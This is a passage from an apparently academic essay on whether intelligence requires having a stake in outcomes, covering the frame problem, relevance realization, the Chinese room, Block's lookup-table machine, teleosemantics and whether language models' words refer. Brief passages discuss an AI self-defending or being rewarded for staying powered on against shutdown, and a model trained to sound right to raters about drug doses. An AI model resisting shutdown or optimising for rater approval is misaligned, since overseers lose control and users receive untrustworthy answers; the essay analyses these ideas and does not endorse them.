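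The third robot fails because labelling a fact irrelevant takes about as long as considering it. To cope, a system must somehow leave most facts unexamined. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw this as a deep barrier to explaining general thought, since almost anything a person knows might be relevant to anything else. Shanahan was more hopeful. He and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for attention, so no central process has to inspect everything. Their proposal does not mention a stake.

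Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, quantifies step 2 using chess. A game of 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen calls this explosion the frame problem, but Dennett's robots failed because of a different problem. The rules of chess define the possible moves, and nothing off the board affects who has won. Chess programs manage by following promising lines deeply and dropping others, and they have no stake in the game. Goldenrod presents a harder problem because nobody has listed it among the things to search.

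The same distinction affects how one can test for the frame problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the problem to language models as written questions. Whoever writes such a question has already done part of the work of selecting what is relevant, since a few sentences about a room leave out almost everything in it.

### Restating the problem

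Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, examined a related difficulty in his 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. A well-structured problem has a definite test for any proposed solution, and a way to represent the starting point, the goal and the permitted steps between them. Designing a house has neither, because the client can't state in advance everything that would make a house acceptable, the possible materials and layouts have no obvious limit, and the client may discover some of her preferences only when she sees a sketch.

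Even when a problem is well structured, whether someone solves it can depend on how they represent it. The mutilated chessboard puzzle is an example. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering exactly two adjacent squares, cover the remaining board?

The task looks possible, because 31 dominoes cover 62 squares. Someone who starts laying dominoes will fail repeatedly, but she can't learn from any one failure whether another arrangement might work, and there are far too many to try by hand. The colours of the squares show that no arrangement works. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so if both missing corners were white, the board has 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Adjacent squares always differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white. Thirty dominoes would use up all the white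 squares and leave two black ones, which the last domino cannot cover.

The puzzle never mentions colour, and on a plain board the solver has to think of colouring the squares herself. Craig Kaplan and Simon found in 1990 that people solved the puzzle more easily when the board drew their attention to the difference between the two kinds of square.

The puzzle supports the idea that choosing what to consider can be most of the work of solving a problem, but it doesn't support step 5. Colour is relevant because of how dominoes fit on squares, however much the solver wants to succeed. Wanting the answer may keep her working longer, but it doesn't show her that colour is relevant.

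Jaeger and colleagues use Simon's own ideas to argue that relevance must come first. Simon held that people manage with heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough in familiar situations. He compared a mind's heuristics and the structure of its surroundings to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which cut only if they fit together. Jaeger and colleagues reply that people can pick a suitable heuristic only if they have already recognised what kind of situation they are in, which requires picking out its relevant features.

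Simon, by contrast, thought that almost every real-world problem is ill structured at first, and that people give it structure a piece at a time. For example, an architect remembers the rules about drainage when she starts on the roof, but did not need them while she was placing the stairs. Simon believed that a program could work the same way if it had a large memory and could retrieve what each piece of work required. If so, step 3 is too strict in requiring selection before planning, because the two can alternate. Jaeger and colleagues could still ask what makes the drainage rules come to mind at the right moment. One possible answer, which does not refer to the architect's welfare, is that she has long experience with roofs.

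In *Open Ended Intelligence*, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas argue that setting a goal already defines a problem, so a definition of intelligence that takes goals as given leaves out how problems are formed, which is where general intelligence begins. They call it absurd to avoid this by giving the agent a universal goal that includes all others, because any actions that served some of the included goals would damage others. In their view, an agent can act intelligently only from a particular perspective, which may develop gradually, as when babies learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, also treats finding problems worth solving as a different skill from solving them.

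The standard definitions do omit this skill, but "forming a problem" can mean two things. A program told to reduce a hospital's waste might discover that most of it is expired drugs, and change the order dates. It has formed a new problem while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Deciding whether waste is worth reducing at all is judgement of ends, and a system could be highly effective across open-ended situations while leaving that decision to others.

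### Where the standard might come from

Those who accept step 5 disagree about what sort of mattering it requires. Dreyfus thought it required human involvement in a situation. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he asked whether detached, logical reasoning might derive from, and be guided by, "lower" forms of intelligence that people share with animals. On this view, people see a chair as something to sit on from the start, because of their bodies, skills and needs, rather than collecting neutral facts and then working out which are important. He found it ironic that computers were brilliant at abstract logic but failed at pattern recognition, which animals can do.

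Machines have since become good at recognising patterns, so that contrast no longer supports Dreyfus. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a hostile reply by the mathematician Seymour Papert to an early version of the critique, had already separated the empirical parts of Dreyfus's theses from the a priori ones. An account of how people do something can be true even if the prediction that computers will never do it is false. But the claim that solving problems depends on something mattering requires the prediction too, because even if human reasoning grew out of bodily involvement, it does not follow that all effective reasoning must.

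Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn" came from an argument about language. To follow an ordinary story, he thought, a reader needs vocabulary, general knowledge and a sense of what the events mean to the people in it. Readers have that sense, he thought, because their own lives can go well or badly. Suppose a guest in a story spills wine on the carpet and moves a chair to cover the stain. A reader who has been embarrassed knows at once that it matters whether the host was looking.

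In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith built on Hobbes's word "reckoning" and Haugeland's complaint. Reckoning is calculation with representations, at which computers already excel. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world the representations describe and who holds them answerable to it. For example, a laboratory system might report a potassium level that would have killed the patient, who is awake and talking. A doctor who cares about the patient rather than the record will reject the figure. A programmer could add a rule against impossible readings, but Smith was concerned with the ability to notice that something is wrong when no rule covers it. Judgement in his sense is mainly about getting the world right, so it is closer to having a stake in the truth than to choosing between goals.

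Supporters of the enactive approach, which the biologist Francisco Varela helped to found, look for mattering in something much simpler than human concern. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, and it dies if it stops. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis. It gives a bacterium a very basic point of view, from which sugar is good and poison is bad.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production is not enough, because it distinguishes only between living and dying. To explain why some conditions are better than others for an organism that is still alive, he added adaptivity, the organism's ability to register that it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive and to act to change course. In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied these ideas to robotics. They argued that giving a robot a body and sensors does not make anything matter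 to it, since its existence does not depend on its own activity. For things to matter to it, an engineer would have to build something that produces and maintains its own identity and regulates its dealings with its surroundings to stay viable. Heylighen makes the same point about today's AI. If a data centre lost power, the AI running there would just stop, without trying to get the power back.

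Jaeger and colleagues combine this biology with the ideas of John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper. Vervaeke uses the term "relevance realization" for the process of picking out what is relevant, which he and his colleagues ascribe to every organism. What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. A porpoise and a paramecium both live in water, but the porpoise has to deal with how water flows, while the paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup it has to drill through.

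In earlier work, Vervaeke described relevance realization in economic terms. An agent divides its limited resources between competing goals and balances opposed strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues observe that a simple repeated algorithm could carry out this process, and that the process presupposes an agent with goals. They trace goals back to fragility. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, so things can be good or bad for it. They conclude that a being that wanted nothing could not realize what is relevant for it.

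"Relevant for it" could mean relevant to the being's own welfare or relevant to the task it is carrying out. In the first sense, the conclusion is true but trivial, since nothing can affect the welfare of something that has none. The dependence claim is about effectiveness, so the conclusion has to hold in the second sense to support it. But goldenrod bears on who will win the race whether or not the system making the forecast has any welfare.

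If every choice of what to consider needed an earlier choice, nobody could ever begin. Organisms can begin because evolution gave them senses, reflexes and preferences that they never had to choose. The threat of an endless series of searches therefore shows that some selecting must happen without prior deliberation, but it does not show that only fragile, living things can have built-in starting points. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that relevance realization is not an algorithm, although they accept that algorithms can imitate it in part. How much that concession matters depends on how good the imitation can get. Organisms do not find every relevant fact either, and they only need to find enough of them to get by.

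### Relevance without a stake

One can accept that selection needs a standard and still deny that the system needs a stake in the outcome. The "no free lunch" theorems give step 4 some support, since a method that beats chance on certain problems has to suit those problems, but training can make it suit them.

A hypothetical robot has records of 200 kitchens it has cleaned. It finished on time in 90 of the 100 kitchens where it soaked the pans first, and in only 60 of the other 100. It also finished on time in 75 of the 100 kitchens with white tiles and 75 of the 100 with blue tiles. Judging only by the number of jobs it finished on time, the robot can learn to look for dirty pans and disregard the colour of the tiles. Unlike Dennett's third robot, it does not stop in each new kitchen to work out that the colour is irrelevant, because after training, colour has no effect on what it does.

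Heylighen, working in the tradition that emphasises autopoiesis, argues along similar lines. He agrees that values act as filters for relevance, and that in organisms they come from the drive to stay alive. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection by rejecting the berry before it can poison the animal. Such mechanisms, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, direct an animal's attention to dangers and opportunities and away from nearly everything else.

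According to Heylighen, language models get their filters from people. The people who wrote the texts a model learns from had already picked out what was worth mentioning, so a model that learns to continue those texts also learns which considerations belong in which contexts. When it answers a question, it gives extra weight to the earlier words that best help it predict the next one, and it picks from a few plausible continuations instead of comparing every possible answer. Heylighen says such models have "acquired preferences", but denies that anything is good or bad for them. If he is right, step 5 is false as it stands, because the standard has to come from what matters to somebody, but not necessarily to the system.

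One weakness of this reply is that AI can avoid an impossible search and still miss the decisive fact. A plausible continuation may leave out goldenrod because people who write about racing seldom mention it. Heylighen himself doubts that AI could get far beyond what people have written without their help. He thinks that gathering meaningful new data takes embodied activity guided by values, and that people working together with instruments and AI do it best. He therefore still thinks AI needs beings to whom things matter to supply what it learns, but he doesn't think it must become such a being itself.

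Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, relies less on human examples. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues, including Satinder Singh and Richard Sutton, put forward the hypothesis that maximising reward could account for all the abilities people associate with intelligence. In one of their examples, a squirrel seeking food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and allow for thieves. In another, a robot rewarded for a clean kitchen needs to perceive, remember and predict what people will do. They argued that in a rich enough environment, one simple aim might produce a broad range of abilities, including the ability to notice whatever affects the reward.

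Reward can be rare and still guide individual decisions. If a robot is rewarded for a clean kitchen only at night, the reward alone doesn't show which of its thousand movements helped. Many reinforcement-learning programs deal with this by using past results to learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. If the robot ends up with a clean kitchen 60% of the time from its current situation, and 90% of the time once the pans are soaking, it can identify soaking them as a good move well before the evening. Heylighen writes that search in unfamiliar territory requires a local guide of this kind to judge whether the next step leads in the right direction.

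Heylighen nevertheless thinks that a system devoted to maximising one quantity would face the frame problem again. He imagines an AI that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to allow for an endless list of obstacles, such as floods, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and its solutions would interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but allows rust. This is a good objection to an agent that tries to list every obstacle and calculate its effects. The agents Silver and colleagues had in mind would instead learn from experience which obstacles tend to reduce their reward. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection. His objection then depends on whether what an agent has learned will cover enough of the situations it has yet to meet.

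### Borrowed standards

Critics reply that these systems' standards come from people. Jaeger and colleagues maintain that a programmer always provides the frame an algorithm works within, even if only indirectly, as in machine learning without labelled examples. Somebody chose the cleaning robot's sensors, gave it kitchens to clean and decided to judge it by how many jobs it finished on time. Bruiger adds that a tool displays only intelligence derived from whoever designs or uses it. He argues that an AI's intelligence belongs to its creators unless the AI is an artificial organism.

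This may well be the right answer to whose standard it is, but it does not support the dependence claim. If a system with a borrowed standard reliably finds the relevant facts, it can be effective without having a stake itself, even if it could never have existed unless somebody had one. Bruiger's conclusion that the intelligence is not really the machine's own is a version of the definitional claim and would have to be defended as one.

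Animals did not devise their standards either. Natural selection gave them their dislike of bitter tastes, for example. But an animal may die if its standard is wrong, whereas the robot loses nothing when a kitchen stays dirty. That is a good reason to say that the animal has a stake, but it does not make the animal's standard more accurate. Heylighen mentions that animals sometimes eat sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous, even though the mistake could kill them.

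However, a standard that a system takes from others might not cover a new kind of situation, because it reflects only what those others had experienced or thought of. On the enactive view, an organism in that situation can still go by whether its own condition is getting better or worse. The dependence claim therefore makes a testable prediction that systems without a stake should do well close to what they were trained on and break down further away, where organisms carry on.

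A fair test would have to separate having something at stake from getting feedback. A hungry rat in an unfamiliar maze gets constant feedback on its progress, while a program that answers one written question gets none. If the program fails, the reason may be the lack of feedback. An experimenter could give the program feedback as often as the rat gets it, while leaving the program with nothing to lose. If the program then did as well as the rat, the rat's advantage would have come from the feedback.

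In the abstract of a planned post, the AI safety researcher Sahil makes a different prediction, that a system will be indifferent to things that never enter its attention. This is a quieter obstacle than the one researchers often worry about, in which a powerful AI pursues its target so strongly that it resists any attempt to change that target. For example, a program that draws up nurses' shifts may have no information about their children. It isn't working against the nurses, but it can't weigh childcare and has no motive to look for more things to weigh. Sahil calls the range of things that a system treats as meaningful its zone of relevance, and ties that zone to having physical "skin in the game".

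Sahil expects that attaching a capable model to a short program that gives it goals will not produce a well-integrated agent. However clever the system was, there would still be gaps in what it attends to, and people could use them to shut it down. It might spot the goldenrod but miss the hand on its own power switch. An engineer could try to close that gap by feeding in readings from the power supply and rewarding the system for staying on. Sahil replies that plugging a part in does not integrate it. This is a claim about machines, and nobody can settle it by analysing the concept of relevance.

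Even if the gaps appeared, they would not prove that a stake was missing, because people can overlook things that matter to them. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes lung cancer, and nobody can see or smell it. People had a stake in the air in their cellars long before anyone thought of measuring the radon in it.

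## Thought experiments about performance without understanding

A radon meter detects a gas that people cannot sense, although nothing matters to the meter. Its reading is about radon, so it has content of a sort, but few people would say the meter understands what radon is. Since 1950, philosophers and computer scientists have imagined machines that perform far better than a meter, some as well as any person, and have asked whether such machines would understand anything.

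### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that defining "think" by ordinary usage would turn the question into an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

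Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and fail to pass for a person in the imitation game, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. But he saw no need to worry about this possibility if a machine did play the game well.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered with an imaginary oral examination. The examiner asks why the first line of the machine's sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use such questions to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it like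 a parrot, and Turing thought Jefferson would accept them too. Otherwise Jefferson would have to hold that the only way to know that someone thinks is to be that person. Turing wrote that people avoid this conclusion by the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

This reply makes a good point about evidence, since conversation is one of the main ways people learn what others understand. But it doesn't show that understanding consists in conversing well. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash, but measles is an infection, and rashes have other causes.

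Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of his test in 2025. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games and identified it correctly in only 27%. Interrogators took ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

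ELIZA, a program invented by Joseph Weizenbaum, picks out key words in what someone types and turns them into questions. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private, according to the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block argued that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its judges are.

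### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, described a man who would fool even perfect judges. Searle was disputing some researchers' claim that programs written by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the short stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer "no", although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

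Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. A computer running the rules as a program would do nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

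According to the systems reply, understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols as well as Searle. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outside the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

John McCarthy disagreed with this step in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the person Mr Hyde and the process the person carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

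Searle's answer assumes that a process inside a person can't have an ability that the person lacks. Suppose a woman who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program as a long series of sums. She can't say what a bishop is, yet doing the sums produces winning moves. Searle could reply that this is mere performance, and he is right that performance alone doesn't prove that the system understands. But questioning the man in English doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding either, because the answers come from Hyde.

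Picturing a man with some rules also makes it easy to underestimate the work involved. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, each used once for every word it writes, needs about 100 billion multiplications per word. At one multiplication a second, a person would take more than 3,000 years to produce one word. This slowness makes it doubtful that anyone can tell what the whole process would be like by imagining a few minutes of the man's work, though it doesn't refute Searle.

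In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a camera and moving arms, so its symbol for a hamburger has some connection with hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself.

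That concession is real, but an engineer who is willing to build robots can accept it. Searle's other point is weaker. Whether a symbol is about hamburgers may depend on what causes it and how the robot uses it, and the man inside can't observe either. Similarly, no single cell in a person's brain can see the hamburger the person is looking at.

### Block's table of conversations

Searle said little about what the rules in his room are like. They might have to be so sophisticated that anything following them would count as intelligent. In 1981, Block described a machine that converses perfectly by a method so simple that no one would call the machine intelligent for using it.

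Block first improved on Turing's test by removing the judge. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He said "capacity" because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid could respond sensibly in other circumstances.

Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the person's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way for the hour. It will respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes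 is one that a programmer thought of and put in the list.

Block estimated the size of the table by assuming, arbitrarily as he admitted, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. This gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible strings. A branching tree that stores a single reply to each remark would be far smaller, but if the person makes 50 of the 100 remarks, it still needs (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>750</sup>, final branches. Even six remarks from the person would require 10<sup>90</sup> branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

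The machine is a counterexample to the definition even though nobody could build it. Suppose someone defines a genuine banknote as one that nobody could distinguish by inspection from the central bank's notes. A perfect forgery would meet this definition without being genuine, because genuineness depends on who printed the note. The definition would be wrong even if perfect forgery were physically impossible. Similarly, a definition of what intelligence consists in must correctly classify any machine that can be described without contradiction. Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

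Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring that the system avoid an explosion in the amount of searching it must do. Block replied that this gives up the original definition, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also found the condition ambiguous. A version of his machine might pass if the system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, but human beings might fail if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

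Block's case counts more against some definitions by effectiveness than others. Legg and Hutter's formula scores only an agent's actions, so a table that produced the same actions in every situation would get the same score. Chollet's definition credits a system for acquiring skill beyond what it already knows, and the table acquires none. Yudkowsky's version considers the resources used, and the table uses more than the universe contains. Anyone who defines intelligence as success achieved through planning, reasoning and problem solving can also agree with Block that the machine is not intelligent, because it does none of these.

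According to Block, the machine lacks a certain richness of information processing, which he guessed might involve general principles for learning and solving problems. He did not say that it is stupid because its words have no connection to the world or because it is indifferent. His example is therefore a good reason to ask how a system gets its results, but it gives little support to the view that intelligence must include meaning.

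*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. This view has some appeal, since an hour of typing is a small part of what people do with language, and the machine could not describe the room it is in or follow directions to the station. Block's answer to this kind of objection was that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different signals, like a camera with a fixed number of black and white dots. A table could then pair every possible history of signals with a movement, and a robot could use the table to act like a person in every situation.

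Language models cannot be using such a table, since no computer could store it. But Block also described a smaller hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and he thought it might do as well as most people. Ruling out this possibility for a particular model is harder and requires problems whose answers the model could not have stored.

### The simulated bedroom

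Searle and Block both imagine systems that perform perfectly and ask what is missing. Sahil, who predicts that AI will be indifferent to anything that never enters its attention, describes a thought experiment in which changing what someone's thoughts are about also makes her less effective. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, retells it in *Questioning Computationalism*.

A woman in bed adjusts the blankets, window and heating to stay comfortable. Without her knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans her and her surroundings and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer. When the simulated room gets too warm, the copy throws off her simulated blanket. The computer can also overheat, and if it does, the copy will stop existing. The copy reasons exactly as the original woman does, but her efforts to keep cool concern simulated temperature and do nothing to protect the computer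 she depends on.

Sahil argues that computation is powerful because the same program can run on many kinds of hardware, but that for the same reason nothing in the program ties its thoughts to the hardware running it. He expects language models to be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves with much determination.

Demski replies that one can tell the copy about the computer, and she can then start to worry about its temperature. But the simulation is perfect only as long as the copy and the original know the same things. Someone who believes that copying the computation copies everything relevant must therefore choose between an exact copy with misdirected concerns and a better-informed copy that is no longer exact. Demski accepts that this is a technical flaw in some arguments for that view, but thinks it is easy to repair.

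Sahil holds that the repair is difficult but not impossible. Demski illustrates this with old video game consoles, which had very little processing power, though a modern computer needs far more to imitate them faithfully. In the bedroom case, the copy would need a thermometer inside the computer and a way to control its fans, and she would still have to keep her simulated body cool.

The case connects content with effectiveness, since nobody can reliably protect a machine without some state that tracks its condition. But the copy's mistake is that she fails to track consequences. She doesn't know the computer exists, so she can't predict what would cool it. If copies can have a stake in anything, she has one in the computer's temperature, but that doesn't help her, while accurate information about the computer and some control over it would.

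### Content from optimisation

The case also raises the question of what makes a thought be about one temperature rather than another. According to teleosemantics, a state's content comes from what the state was selected or optimised to track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories rely on the biological notion of function, as in the claim that a function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin. Their supporters usually take something's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

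Ruth Millikan, who set out one of the most influential versions in 1984, used the example of honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive at an angle that varies with the nectar's direction, and other bees then fly that way. Such dances helped earlier bees survive only when there was nectar in that direction, so on Millikan's theory the dance means that there is nectar there, and it is false if there is none.

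The theory's main advantage is that it explains how a state can be false. Smoke is evidence of fire, but smoke without fire isn't false. A dance can be, because selection gave it a function that it can fail to perform.

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski generalises the idea by saying that a symbol means whatever someone or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. The optimiser can be evolution, an engineer, or a training method such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Lies seem to be a problem for this view, because a person who lies that the sun is green has not tried to make the words match the sun. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski replies that the words keep their meaning because the wider community works to keep them accurate, for example by correcting someone who calls a hose a "wire".

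Demski has also tried to state mathematically when one person can treat another's state as a belief about something. Suppose Alice thinks a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and Bob has glimpsed it. Alice treats Bob's estimate as being about the coin if she would adopt it on learning what it was:

P<sub>Alice</sub>(heads | Bob's probability of heads is p) = p

If Bob says 90% and Alice knows that he is right nine times out of ten when he says this, she moves from 50% to 90%. If he were only guessing, she would stay at 50%. The formula uses only probabilities, but it makes content relative to an observer. It also must be applied carefully, because if Alice had seen the coin clearly, she would ignore Bob even though his belief would still be about the coin. Demski therefore uses what Alice believed before she looked.

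If some theory of this kind is right, content comes with effectiveness and doesn't have to be added separately. Consider a program that predicts drug shortages and places orders for a hospital. In training, it does well only if one of its internal numbers rises and falls with the amount of insulin on the shelves. Training therefore preserves and strengthens that link, and on the teleosemantic view the number comes to be about insulin. The dependence claim could then be true of content, but critics of the effectiveness view would gain little from it, because training for effectiveness would already have supplied the meaning they asked for.

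It can be unclear what selection has optimised a state to track. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Its ancestors survived because they caught flies, but they caught them by reacting to anything small, dark and moving. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's brain state means "fly", "food" or something vaguer.

### Systems with no history

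The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman case. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, its particles form an exact physical duplicate of a man. The Swampman walks to the man's house, greets his friends and goes back to work on his papers. Nothing selected or trained the states of his brain, so on a strict teleosemantic view none of them is about anything. But he would plan and solve problems as well as the original man. If the strict view is correct, he is effective even though his brain states have no content, and the dependence claim fails for content in at least this imaginary case.

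In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". In the historical sense, a state is optimised only if something shaped it to fit the world. In the structural sense, it counts as optimised if treating it that way helps people predict what it will do. The Swampman's thoughts have content in the structural sense. But so would drifting dust that happened to spell "1+1=2", and in a large enough universe, dust probably does this somewhere. Demski considers both definitions acceptable. He adds that even in the historical sense, the Swampman's thoughts might not lack content for long, because his brain would begin correcting them as soon as he looked around.

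One of Demski's commenters suggests that the two cases differ because the Swampman has mechanisms that produce internal states and others that use them to guide action, while the dust has neither. This keeps the dust meaningless, but it abandons the idea that content depends on history. For the question of intelligence, the suggestion has an advantage over both of Demski's options, because consequence-tracking requires exactly these mechanisms.

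The philosopher David Papineau rejects the objection itself. He compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. That discovery was about the liquid in actual rivers, so an imaginary liquid that behaves just like water doesn't refute it. In his view, teleosemantics likewise has to explain only actual thinkers, all of which have a history.

### What imagined cases can show

Papineau dismisses an impossible case and Block relies on one, but they can both be right, because the force of an imaginary counterexample depends on the kind of claim it is used against. Block was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and such a claim has to hold in every case one can coherently describe. Papineau was defending a theory about what content turns out to be in the real world.

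A definition of intelligence can also be a proposal to replace a vague word with an exact one for some purpose, such as building useful machines. Block considered this possibility and replied that nobody had given any reason to think a purely behavioural definition would be fruitful in science. That is the right kind of objection to a proposal, but it needs evidence about how useful the definition is, which a thought experiment about a toaster-like machine can't provide.

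People's reactions to a case also depend on how it is described. Block once imagined a robot run by an army of little people and thought it obvious that the robot had no mind. William Lycan replied that someone who shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain would see nothing that looked like a mind either. Block agreed that this changed his intuitions, and he warned against relying on any intuition without asking where it came from. He thought his judgement about the table survived such scrutiny because it came from the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. The intuition about the Chinese room is harder to trace. It might reflect a real absence of understanding, or only the fact that the story is told from the man's point of view. Either way, the room does not test the dependence claim, because Searle stipulated that the answers were perfect.

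### Whether language models' words refer

Language models are a real case to compare with the imaginary ones. In 1990, Stevan Harnad anticipated the problem they raise when he asked how symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese. He thought some symbols would have to get their meaning from the machine's ability to recognise and sort the things they name.

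In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which messages usually follow which, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can keep up small talk. But when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful advice, because it has never encountered anything that the words stand for.

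This is a version of the dependence claim for content, and its prediction has not held up well for today's models. Models trained on much more text than two islanders could exchange can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus in the story may have failed because it had read so little. Whether the words refer to anything is a separate question that can't be settled by showing that the advice is good.

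Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words may well refer to things, even if the model has never seen or touched anything. People who know almost nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still talk about him, because they picked up the name from others whose use of it leads back to him. The text a model learns from also has a history that connects its words to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that it is not, because a speaker must also intend to use a name as others do. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a model can have such an intention, which is hard to settle by studying its answers more closely.

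An inherited reference of this kind would be a very thin sort of meaning, because it wouldn't show that anything inside the model tracks what its words stand for. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for such tracking in a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, but the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves legal in the new position. An Othello board is far simpler than the world, but the result shows that learning to predict symbols can produce internal states that track the situation those symbols describe.

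Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply teleosemantics to the same question, arguing that a model's states can be about the world if they carry information about it and training has selected them for doing so. In their view, giving a model a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They think the case is strongest for models trained further on people's judgements of their answers, since those judgements can depend on whether an answer is true.

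A supporter of Sahil's position would object that software never gets feedback from the world outside the computer. In a dialogue in Demski's *Questioning Computationalism*, one character makes this objection and the other brings up heat-seeking missiles. A missile can never learn from hitting its target, because the hit destroys it, but it still steers towards the target by the heat it detects. Human raters may likewise give a model indirect contact with the facts. But as the dialogue also points out, errors in the go-between can go uncorrected when feedback is indirect. If raters reward confident answers about drug doses without checking them, training will optimise the model's words to sound right to the raters, and there will be less reason to say that those words are about the doses.

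## Whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having

A model trained to please its raters may become very good at it even if nothing in its training leads it to evaluate whether pleasing them is worthwhile. On the effectiveness view, failing to evaluate this goal doesn't make the model less intelligent. Critics disagree because they think intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. Much of the dispute concerns the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012.

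### The orthogonality thesis

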